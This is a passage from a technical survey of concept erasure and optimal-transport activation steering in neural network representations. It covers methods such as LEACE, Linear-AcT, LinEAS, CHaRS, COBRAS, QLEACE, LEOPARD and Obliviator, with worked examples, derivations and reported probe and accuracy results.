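| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
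| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information and that SAL does more collateral damage than LEACE. The second conclusion is well supported because both methods remove the same linear information and SAL did worse on all seven models.

The first is harder to quantify. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted tokens worse than token frequencies alone would. Losing part-of-speech information cannot explain all of that, because predicting from frequencies requires no knowledge of grammar. Some of the harm probably came from giving later layers activations unlike any in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, since it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change.

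During scrubbing with LEACE, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. This could happen because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection of centred data, can lengthen a vector. In the four-point example, it moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing the LEACE and SAL matrices whenever LEACE would increase the total variance, using just enough SAL to keep the variance at its original level. The mixture still achieves linear guardedness because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

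### What a probe can still find

The guarantee covers expected convex loss, but not every use of a linear score. For example, LEACE does not change the groups {2, 4} and {1, 5} from the first section, so the threshold at 4.5 still sorts three of the four points correctly.

A score can also rank members of two groups better than chance when the groups have equal means. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The groups {0, 0, 3} and {1, 1, 1} both have mean 1, but a member of the second group scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 2/3.

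The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. Means and covariances estimated from a sample are slightly wrong, so a small difference between the true group means survives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the concept is strongly encoded, the squared size of this difference in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of fitting examples. Using ten times as much data therefore reduces the squared size to about a tenth.

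He and colleagues tested LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using representations from four vision models and averaging over 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The mathematics guarantees this result, so it is not evidence of how well LEACE works on new data. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the vision model, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Estimation error thus left a little information that linear probes could detect, and much more survived in nonlinear form.

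Pont and Garth found the same on four other datasets. Their score is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction:

| Concept | Linear probe before | Neural probe before | Neural probe after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water behind a bird | 80.2 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| Gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Dialect of a tweet | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation | 41.6 | 42.8 | 36.0 |

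After LEACE, the linear probe scored below 10 on all four, but the neural probe lost at most seven points. If the groups had been Gaussian with equal covariances, LEACE would have made them identical and the neural probe would have scored at chance. The groups must therefore differ in more than their means, which is why Simai and colleagues, among others, develop nonlinear erasers.

### What else the edit removes

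LEACE removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and at most k − 1 for a concept with k values. The formula also applies to concepts that are lists of continuous measurements, but the guarantee then covers only squared-error loss. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* that if such a concept has enough independent measurements to correlate with every direction of the representation, the only matrix P that sends all the covariances to zero is the zero matrix. LEACE then maps every input to the overall mean.

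Exact erasure can remove useful features even when they are only weakly correlated with the concept. In an example by Tello Ayala and colleagues, two useful features each had a correlation of 0.3 with a measurement in the concept, which therefore explained 9% of their variance, and exact erasure removed both features completely. Erasing a two-valued concept can also remove useful information when the concept is correlated with the task. For this case, He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means separately within each task class.

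Erasure can also change how similar two inputs appear. In the four-point example, (2, 1) and (0, 1) start at distance 2 and end at the same point. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove traces of a document's source from its representation, and warns that the edit might itself bias measures of similarity between documents.

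## How does optimal transport move a whole distribution?

Optimal transport can remove the differences in spread, correlation and shape that LEACE leaves, because it moves different points by different amounts. Like mean-shift steering, it edits only the source group.

The exact transport map makes the two group distributions identical. It is easy to find when the representation is a single number, but estimating it for activations with thousands of coordinates would take far more data than anyone has. Practical methods therefore use simpler maps with weaker guarantees.

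### Matching by rank

On a line, the plan with the smallest total squared distance pairs source and target points by rank. For two source points a < a′ and two target points b < b′, sending a to b′ and a′ to b, instead of keeping the order, raises the total by 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b). Uncrossing any crossed pair therefore lowers the total.

The same rule for whole distributions gives the quantile map:

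$$T(x)=Q_B(F_A(x))$$

Here F_A(x) is the share of the source group at or below x, and Q_B(p) is the value with a share p of the target group at or below it. The map sends a source point at the 90th percentile to the target's 90th percentile. If the source distribution is continuous, the map reproduces the target distribution exactly, whatever the target's shape. It can split one cluster into two, which no affine map can do.

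*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes the extra step needed when two finite groups differ in size. Each group's points are placed in order along a scale from 0 to 1, and each point gets an interval as long as its weight. Each source point then sends weight to the target points whose intervals overlap its own. For example, with two equally weighted source points and three equally weighted target points at 0, 3 and 6, the lower source point covers the interval from 0 to 1/2. It sends a weight of 1/3 to the target at 0 and 1/6 to the target at 3.

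That is a valid transport plan but not a map, because a map sends each point to only one place. A common remedy is barycentric projection, which sends each source point to the weighted average of its destinations. In this example, the source points go to 1 and 5. The mean is right, but the variance is 4 instead of the target's 6. Averaging destinations can always shrink the spread like this.

### The part of the cost that a shift leaves

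An earlier section gave the rule that the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared distance between the centred distributions. The proof is short. Let X and Y be a source point and its partner under any plan, and let X̄ and Ȳ be the same points with their group means subtracted. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\bar X-\bar Y\|^2$$

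because the cross term averages to zero. The first part is the same for every plan, so choosing the best pairing only reduces the second. A mean shift pays the first part in full and leaves the second untouched.

Suppose the source is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 2, and the target is Gaussian with mean 3 and SD 1. The quantile map between two Gaussians is a straight line:

$$T(x)=\mu_B+\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(x-\mu_A)=3+\frac{x}{2}$$

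The squared distance is 3² + (2 − 1)² = 10. The shift pays 9 and leaves 1, but that small remainder matters a great deal for unusual inputs:

| Source value | After the shift | After transport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, at the target mean | 3, at the target mean |
| 2 | 5, 2 SDs above the mean | 4, 1 SD above the mean |
| 4 | 7, 4 SDs above the mean | 5, 2 SDs above the mean |

Transport keeps each point the same number of SDs from the mean. The shift moves a source value that was only mildly unusual to 4 SDs above the target mean, a level a Gaussian exceeds only about three times in 100,000. Rodríguez and colleagues warn of this danger.

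### The Gaussian map in many dimensions

With many coordinates, the map between two Gaussians must also change the correlations. A matrix W takes the place of the ratio of SDs:

$$T(x)=\mu_B+W(x-\mu_A),\qquad W=\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}$$

Multiplying out WΣ_AW gives Σ_B, so the edited group has the target's covariance. Many other matrices also produce this covariance. For example, we could whiten the source data, rotate them by any angle, and then give them the target's covariance. Abdullaev and colleagues note that W is the only positive definite solution, so it stretches or squeezes the cloud along perpendicular axes without rotating it.

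Avoiding rotation keeps the cost down. For centred data, a matrix that produces the right covariance moves the points by a mean squared distance of

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_A)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, and the formula above makes tr(WΣ_A) as large as possible. In one dimension the total is (σ_A − σ_B)², the 1 in the example.

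For a two-dimensional example, let both groups have mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate. The coordinates are uncorrelated in the source group and have a correlation of 0.96 in the target group. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The optimal transport map moves (1, 1) out to (1.4, 1.4) and (1, −1) in to (0.2, −0.2), which turns a round cloud into a narrow diagonal one. The squared Wasserstein distance is 0.8. A mean shift does nothing here because the two distributions already have the same mean.

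Singh and colleagues also derived this formula for mean-and-covariance matching, which they named MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals). Their derivation requires invertible covariances but not Gaussian data. However, the formula ensures that the whole distributions match only when the data are Gaussian.

*Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) extends the match of whole distributions beyond Gaussian data. The distributions can have any shape, as long as an affine map with a symmetric positive definite matrix, which stretches along perpendicular axes and then shifts, carries the source onto the target. The formula then recovers that map, which is the optimal one.

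Without that condition, the formula can miss a large difference. The first section's eight numbers, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, have the same mean and variance as {−1, 1}, so the Gaussian map between them leaves every point in place. But matching the two distributions by rank would move each number by 1, so the squared Wasserstein distance between them is still 1.

Matching covariances also removes what Singh and colleagues call bias by neighbours, where representations of the same gender are closer together, on average, than representations of different genders. The average squared distance between two members of one group is twice the trace of its covariance. Between members of different groups, it is the sum of the two traces plus the squared distance between the means. These averages are all equal once the means and covariances match. After a mean shift alone, members of the group with less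 spread are still closer to each other, on average, than to members of the other group.

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map to change a fact a language model has learned. The source group contains last-layer activations for prompts about the old fact, including paraphrases and consequences such as "The son of the US president is". The target group contains activations for the same prompts preceded by text that makes the model give the new answer. At run time, *SAKE* edits an input's representation only if it lies within a chosen distance of the centre of the source examples. A larger distance includes more paraphrases of the fact, but also more unrelated prompts.

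### Linear-AcT fits one line per coordinate

Linear-AcT, the main method in Rodríguez and colleagues' work on activation transport, avoids large matrices by treating each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional problem. For each training sentence, it averages the coordinate over the sentence's tokens. It then sorts the source averages and the target averages, pairs them by rank, and fits a line ωa + β through the pairs by least squares:

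$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2},\qquad \beta=m_B-\omega m_A$$

The values ã₍ᵢ₎ and b̃₍ᵢ₎ are the sorted source and target values minus their means, m_A and m_B. The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the sum of squared target values in the denominator, so its formula does not minimise the paper's intended squared error. The ICLR 2025 version has the formula above.

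In the small example with A = {−1, 1} and B = {1, 5}, the correct slope is 4/2 = 2, and the line 2x + 3 maps A exactly onto B. The misprinted slope is 4/8 = 1/2, which would send A to {2.5, 3.5} and make the group narrower when it should become wider.

Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the least-squares line is not the Gaussian map. Its slope is r σ_B/σ_A, where r is the correlation between the sorted source and target values. If the groups differ only in location and scale, r is 1 and the two maps agree. Otherwise r is below 1 and the edited group has too little variance. For the eight numbers and a target with four values at −1 and four at 1, the slope is 1/2 and the edited variance is a quarter of the target's.

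Among increasing lines, the least-squares line used by Linear-AcT leaves the smallest Wasserstein distance to the target. In the eight-number example, the squared distance is 0.75, compared with 1 for the Gaussian map. But like a mean shift, Linear-AcT guarantees only that the means match on the training averages.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, each on activations that the earlier maps have already edited, as Belrose and colleagues did for concept scrubbing.

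In the Gaussian example, a strength of λ = 0.5 averages the original and transported values, giving a group with mean 1.5 and SD 1.5, halfway between source and target on both measures. The upper limit of λ = 1 matters more here than for a mean shift, where doubling the strength moves the group too far but keeps its shape. At strength λ the transport map is 3λ + (1 − λ/2)x, so λ = 2 would send every input to 6, and λ = 3 would reverse the order of the points.

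Linear-AcT also has a support rule. To suppress a concept, it edits only values between the smallest and largest source averages in the training data, because a few hundred sentences provide little evidence about values outside that range. To induce a concept, it edits every value.

The rule avoids extrapolation, but it creates a jump at each end of the range. If the source averages in the Gaussian example ran from −4 to 4, the map would send −4 to 1 and leave −4.01 unchanged. The rule also makes the edit nonlinear, so unlike an affine edit, it can't be merged into a neighbouring layer's weights.

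### LinEAS fits all the layers together

Fitting layers in order lets each map adapt to earlier ones, but not change to help later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, blame this for poor results on new inputs. Their alternative, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), also uses maps with one slope and one shift per coordinate, but trains them all at once.

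The training loss adds up the one-dimensional squared Wasserstein distances over every layer ℓ and coordinate j:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u^{\ell j}_{(i)}-v^{\ell j}_{(i)}\right)^2$$

The sorted values u come from source inputs that pass through the edited model, and the sorted values v come from target inputs that pass through the original model. The model's own weights stay fixed, but gradients flow back through its layers, so a mismatch at layer 20 can change the map at layer 5. To reduce toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues trained the maps for 1,000 steps on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

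Training can also include a penalty that pulls slopes towards 1 and shifts towards 0. One part acts on single coordinates and another on whole layers, so training can leave most of the model unedited. Fitting each layer separately offers no comparable way to choose which layers to edit, because it never compares them.

### What separate coordinates miss

Neither Linear-AcT nor LinEAS can change how strongly two coordinates within a layer correlate. Applying a line with positive slope to a coordinate leaves the correlation unchanged, and a negative slope only reverses its sign. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates already have the right means and variances, so Linear-AcT makes no change and LinEAS has zero loss at that layer.

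The groups remain easy to tell apart because the difference between the two coordinates varies much more in the source group (SD about 1.41) than in the target group (SD about 0.28). If the groups are Gaussian and equally common, a probe that checks whether this difference is small identifies the group about 82% of the time.

Maps at later layers can correct some of this. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂ as a single coordinate, the difference in correlation becomes a difference in that coordinate's spread, which the map at that layer can correct. But this works only for combinations that the network computes as coordinates.

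Sorting each coordinate separately also mixes values from different examples. A sentence can rank third in one coordinate and ninetieth in the next, so its targets come from different sentences. Together, these targets may not resemble the activation of any real text.

### CHaRS moves clusters

A single affine map, even with a full matrix, can move two parts of a group in opposite directions only if the shift varies linearly with position. This can be too restrictive. For example, insults and threats are both toxic, but removing toxicity might require different changes for each. Abdullaev and colleagues designed CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering) for such cases.

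Abdullaev and colleagues model each group as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The Gaussian formula could then give a map for every pair of source and target clusters, with a transport plan specifying how to pair them. But the formula requires a covariance matrix for each cluster, and estimates of these matrices are noisy. They therefore assume that paired clusters have equal covariances, which reduces each Gaussian map to a shift between cluster centres.

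The practical method works as follows:

1. Divide each group into K clusters with the k-means algorithm, and record each cluster's centre and share of the points.
2. Find a transport plan between the two sets of centres, with squared distance as the cost.
3. Give each source cluster a displacement, from its centre to the weighted average of the target centres that the plan assigns to it.
4. Move each new activation by a weighted average of these displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters.

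The second step uses entropic transport, which favours plans that spread their weight. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes such a plan quickly. It starts with a table of weights exp(−cost/ε), which are large for nearby centres, and alternately rescales the rows and columns until their sums match the cluster shares. A larger ε spreads each cluster over more targets.

Suppose the source has equal clusters at 0 and 10, and the target has equal clusters at 1 and 15. A sharp plan pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 15, which gives displacements of +1 and +5. A completely blurred plan collapses both source clusters into one at the target mean of 8, with displacements of +8 and −2.

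In both cases, the displacements average 3, the difference between the group means. Makarov proves that for any plan, the displacements weighted by cluster size average to the mean difference. The same is true of any edit that carries the source mean to the target mean, because the average displacement equals the change in the mean.

CHaRS can therefore differ from a mean shift only if an activation's weights on the clusters differ from the cluster sizes. With the default settings of the released code, the two are nearly equal. In Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, the average displacement differed from the mean difference by 0.7 to 2.7% of the mean difference's length. According to Makarov, this happens because those settings build clusters from averages of whole texts. The centres of these clusters lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is about equally far from all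 of them.

The bandwidth, which controls how quickly a cluster's weight falls with distance, has the largest effect. At the default value, one cluster in the nearer half can outweigh another in that half by at most a factor of about 2.7. At a tenth of that value, the factor can reach about 22,000. With this narrower bandwidth and 32 clusters fitted to individual tokens, the average displacement on new prompts differed from the mean difference by 17 to 22%.

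Even with a sharp transport plan, CHaRS makes the groups identical only in special cases. Each cluster keeps its internal shape as it moves, so paired clusters must already have the same shape and size. Activations that lie between clusters move by a blend of those clusters' displacements.

### A random path between the groups

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduced COBRAS in July 2026. The method works with individual examples instead of clusters. It treats activations as points on a sphere because their lengths vary little at a given layer. In four models, the standard deviation of their lengths was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean. COBRAS changes an activation's direction and then restores its length.

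A Schrödinger bridge makes the smallest change to a random motion, here Brownian motion on the sphere, that lets points start out distributed like the undesired group and end up distributed like the desired one. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new motion from the original, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

For a finite set of examples, optimal transport assigns a weight to every pairing of an undesired example with a desired one. These weights form an entropic transport plan, with a cost based on the squared angle between the paired examples. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the plan, as it does for CHaRS.

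To steer a new activation, COBRAS averages the directions from it to the desired examples and subtracts the average direction to the undesired ones. Examples get more weight if they are nearby and if the fitted plan links them to nearby examples of the other group. COBRAS then moves the activation a short step in the resulting direction, recomputes the direction, and repeats.

The plan matches both sets of examples exactly, but the steered activations are not guaranteed to match the desired ones, because COBRAS uses only the direction and sets the length of each step by separate rules. The method is closer to gradient ascent than to applying a transport map. The paper shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the direction becomes the one in which the density of desired activations rises fastest relative to the density of undesired ones. According to the paper, this result does not make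 the practical rule optimal.

Keeping every example also slows the model down. The amount of computation grows with the number of desired examples times the number of undesired ones. In tests on LLaMA3.1-8B, COBRAS increased decoding time by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the increase to 7%, with a small loss in truthfulness.

### How much data a map needs

A map with more free parameters needs more data to estimate. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so a mean shift has 2,304 parameters and Linear-AcT has 4,608. A full Gaussian map has about 2.66 million, even though its matrix is symmetric.

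The source covariance must also be invertible, which requires more examples than coordinates. The representations of 32 sentences vary around their mean in at most 31 directions, so their estimated variance is zero in the other 2,273 directions in Gemma-2-2B. Flamary and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to replace the estimated covariance Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αI for a small α.

A very small α can send new inputs far from the target mean. Suppose the source sample has no variance in some direction, the target has a variance of 1 there, and the direction is a principal axis of both covariances. With α = 10⁻⁶, the value used for image data, the map stretches that direction about a thousandfold. A new input that deviates from the source mean by 0.1 in that direction would end up about 100 from the target mean.

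With enough data, the error falls at a reasonable rate. Flamary and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average distance between the estimated and true Gaussian maps is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{r_A}\;\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r_A}{n_A}},\sqrt{\frac{r_B}{n_B}}\right)$$

apart from terms that depend on how high the probability must be. Here n_A and n_B are the sample sizes. The effective rank r of each group is its total variance divided by the variance in its widest direction. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound.

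This rate is dimension-free in the sense that the number of coordinates does not affect how the error falls with n, but it can affect the size of the error. The proof assumes that the variance in every direction lies between two fixed positive constants. Under that assumption, the effective rank and the error bound both grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. Computing the map also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates, so doubling a layer's width makes this computation take eight times as long.

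Without a structural assumption such as linearity, the map is much harder to estimate. Flamary and colleagues cite a result of Hütter and Rigollet that, with n samples in d dimensions, the error of the best possible estimator can fall as slowly as n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error requires 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. This is why methods for language models use lines, clusters or local averages instead of estimating the exact map.

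The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. Dixon and colleagues object that transport methods usually weight every example equally, so weak or off-topic ones distort the target. They give more weight to examples with high influence, an estimate of how much training on an example would raise the model's probability of text that expresses the concept. They then match by rank using these weights, which moves the source towards a target distribution in which the clearest examples count most. If the weights are very unequal, only a few examples determine the map, and estimation error grows again.

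### The cheapest pairing can be the wrong one

Simai and colleagues' standard for steering requires sending each input to its true counterpart, but even a perfect estimate of the transport map may not do this. Optimal transport finds the pairing that moves points the least overall, which Flamary and colleagues justify as the one requiring the least effort. A neural network isn't guaranteed to encode a concept with the least effort, so the true pairing may be different.

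Flamary and colleagues' result about affine maps implies that optimal transport recovers the true counterparts if changing the concept stretches the representation along perpendicular axes and shifts it. In one dimension, any increasing change is enough, because it keeps the points in the same order.

Rotations violate the condition. Suppose the source has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and changing the concept rotates every point by 90 degrees. The target then has variances of 1 and 4. The true counterpart of (2, 0) is (0, 2), but the Gaussian map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, which sends the point to (1, 0). The edited group has the right covariance, and the right distribution if the data are Gaussian, but almost no point lands on its true counterpart.

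An even simpler failure occurs when changing the concept turns x into −x and the source distribution is symmetric around zero. The two group distributions are then identical and the Wasserstein distance is zero, so neither transport nor a mean shift moves anything. This is fine for erasure, because no probe can recover the concept from x, but steering fails completely because every input except zero should have moved.

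A second coordinate that records the original value u does not solve the problem. The source points now have the form (u, u) and the target points the form (v, −v), so a probe can easily separate the groups. But the squared distance between a source point and a target point is 2u² + 2v². Every pairing of the groups therefore has the same total squared distance, so optimal transport cannot identify the true one.

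Transport can also change properties unrelated to the concept. In the earlier example, 90% of group A was at 0 and 90% of group B was at 2. If those values stand for two topics, matching the distributions requires moving 80% of group A from one topic to the other. The result would pass every probe for the concept, but most of the edited inputs would be about the wrong topic.

Researchers can avoid the pairing problem by using contrastive pairs, writing each prompt both with and without the concept. They then know which activations belong together, at least for those prompts, and can fit a map to the pairs by ordinary regression or use them to check a transport map. Linear-AcT and LinEAS discard the pairing when they sort each coordinate.

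## Can every trace of a concept be erased?

Erasure is easier than steering in one respect, because any edit that makes the group distributions identical erases the concept, regardless of how it pairs points across the groups. The hard part is keeping the other information in the representations.

### Quadratic LEACE

QLEACE, or quadratic LEACE, goes one step beyond equal means. It gives every group the same mean and covariance, and Quirke and Belrose derived the shared values that require the smallest mean squared edit. They are the mean and covariance of the Wasserstein barycentre of Gaussians that have the groups' means and covariances. The shared mean is the weighted average of the group means. The shared covariance S solves

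$$S=\sum_i \lambda_i\left(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}$$

where λᵢ is the share of inputs in group i and Σᵢ is that group's covariance. An iterative algorithm finds S, and the Gaussian transport map then moves each group to the shared mean and covariance. With a single coordinate, the shared standard deviation is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations. If two equally common groups have standard deviations of 1 and 3, QLEACE gives both a standard deviation of 2. This is the smallest edit even if the data are not Gaussian.

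Like oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs each input's label and can write it back into the data. For example, image pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so all images lie inside a box. QLEACE stretches and shifts this box differently for each class, and a network can learn to recognise the class from the new box's shape. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Quirke and Belrose found that ConvNeXt networks, a modern design, performed better on the edited images than on the originals, an effect they call backfiring.

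Applying one affine map x → Px + b to every input avoids backfiring, but it can usually equalise the covariances only by discarding dimensions. The map must satisfy PΣ_A Pᵀ = PΣ_B Pᵀ. In one dimension, with variances of 1 and 4, only P = 0 works. In d dimensions, if Σ_A − Σ_B has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, the map can keep at most d − max(p, q) dimensions. If no eigenvalue is zero, it must discard at least half of the dimensions.

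Quirke and Belrose's label-free approximation, ALF-QLEACE, therefore removes only part of the quadratic information. It first applies LEACE. It then finds the direction in which one class's variance differs most from the average over classes, projects that direction out, and repeats.

### How much information must an eraser discard?

Full independence is a stricter requirement, but in principle it can be achieved while losing very little information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the loss using two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | C) is the uncertainty that remains once C is known. The mutual information I(R; X) is the number of bits of information R provides about X.

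Let R be an erased representation that the eraser computes from X alone. If R is independent of the concept C, then

$$I(R;X)=I(R;C)+I(R;X\mid C)=I(R;X\mid C)\le H(X\mid C)$$

If X determines the concept, this limit equals H(X) − H(C), so erasing a concept with two equally common values requires losing only one bit. For example, suppose four equally likely points form two groups, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. Merging x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ hides which group a point belongs to and keeps one of the original two bits.

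A deterministic eraser can reach the limit only if the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Suppose instead that the two points in group A have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and those in group B have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The paper states that the limit is out of reach in such cases, but an eraser that chooses its output at random can reach it by using a third output value. The table shows how it divides each point's probability among the outputs:

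| Original point | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first point (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second point (0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, first point (0.9) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, second point (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both groups produce the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the output is independent of the group. Anyone who knows both the output and the group can recover the original point, which is the condition for reaching the limit.

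The limit is measured in bits, including bits that a later program cannot use. If all points in each group are equally likely, an eraser can pair the groups' points at random and still reach the limit, but this may scatter similar inputs far apart. The eraser also needs each group's distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* estimates these distributions by smoothing over the samples, which is difficult for the 3,072-dimensional text embeddings in one of its experiments. In that experiment, its method still removed more of the concept than earlier methods did, with similar utility.

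### Measuring dependence

Instead of estimating the distributions, an eraser can learn to make a measure of dependence small. One such measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present it as an extension of ordinary covariance. LEACE makes the covariance between the representation's coordinates and the label zero. HSIC does the same calculation with kernel features φ of the representation and ψ of the concept:

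$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,C)=\left\|\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi(R),\psi(C)\big)\right\|^2_{\mathrm{HS}}$$

This is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of R and every feature of C. With n examples, the usual estimate is tr(KHLH)/n², where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of representations, L contains those for all pairs of labels, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts the averages.

As with MMD, the kernel determines what HSIC can detect. With inner-product kernels, HSIC detects only differences between means, while with Gaussian kernels it is zero only if R and C are independent.

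For a concept with two values, HSIC is a multiple of MMD². If we write the labels as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and use an inner-product kernel for them, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,C)=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

where p is the share of inputs in one group. The groups {2, 4} and {1, 5} from the first section have an MMD² of 0.45 with a Gaussian kernel, so their HSIC is about 0.056. Methods that minimise HSIC and MMD are therefore looking for the same differences. They differ mainly in which edits they allow and how they preserve other information.

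### LEOPARD learns a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger named their method LEOPARD. It projects every representation onto r dimensions, using concept labels but no task labels. The projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and training minimises

$$\gamma\,\|U^{\top}U-I\|^2+\mathrm{MMD}^2(PX_A,PX_B)$$

The first term keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular and of length 1, and γ sets its weight. The second term compares the projected groups, using five Gaussian kernels of different widths to detect differences at several scales. For more than two groups, LEOPARD adds up the MMD² of every pair. After training, it replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

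The cascaded version of LEOPARD, which applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, hides the concept better. On biographies, with 150 dimensions left, LEOPARD alone reduced a neural probe's accuracy on gender to 82.1%, while the cascaded version reduced it to 55.9%. The cascaded version also reduced accuracy on professions more, to 65.5% compared with 75.5% for LEOPARD alone.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on BERT representations of the biographies and on representations of tweets. The tweets come from a dataset called DIAL, whose "race" label records whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. The tasks were to predict a person's profession and a tweet's sentiment. For comparison, the table includes KRaM, an earlier method that trains a nonlinear network to erase the concept:

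| Data and edit | Dimensions left | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no edit | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Biographies, LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Biographies, cascaded LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| Biographies, cascaded LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Biographies, cascaded LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Biographies, KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Tweets, no edit | 300 | 88.0% | 75.8% |
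| Tweets, LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| Tweets, cascaded LEOPARD | 75 | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Tweets, cascaded LEOPARD | 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| Tweets, KRaM | 168 | 53.7% | 73.9% |

Guessing the concept gives 53.5% accuracy on the biographies and 50% on the tweets. LEACE only lowered the probe's accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 84.5%, so the probe relied mostly on information other than the difference between means.

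LEOPARD did better than KRaM on the biographies but worse on the tweets, where KRaM hid the dialect more fully and preserved more of the sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's projection, which must discard many dimensions to remove a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. One reason it must do so is that LEOPARD applies a single affine map to every input, and such a map can match groups with different covariances only by discarding dimensions.

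### Obliviator erases in rounds

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, replaces the projection with neural networks. Earlier kernel methods mapped representations into a space of kernel features and applied linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues argue that this stops only linear predictors in that space, so a probe that computes nonlinear functions of those features may still detect the concept. Obliviator instead trains an encoder so that even the kernel features of its output do not covary with the concept.

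Each round has two steps. In the first, an encoder turns its input Xᵢ into R and minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,C)-\tau_x\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X)-\tau_i\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X_i)-\tau_y\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Y)$$

Here X is the original representation, Y is the task label, and the weights τ determine how strongly the encoder preserves each kind of information. The supervised version uses task labels, while the unsupervised version leaves out the last term and relies on X and Xᵢ to preserve useful information.

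The second step looks for combinations of R's kernel features that have zero covariance with the concept's features, and selects those that covary most with X, Xᵢ and, in the supervised version, Y. These become the input to the next round. This step strengthens weak but useful signals. The encoder might otherwise discard them because HSIC adds all the dependencies into one number, and weak ones contribute little to it.

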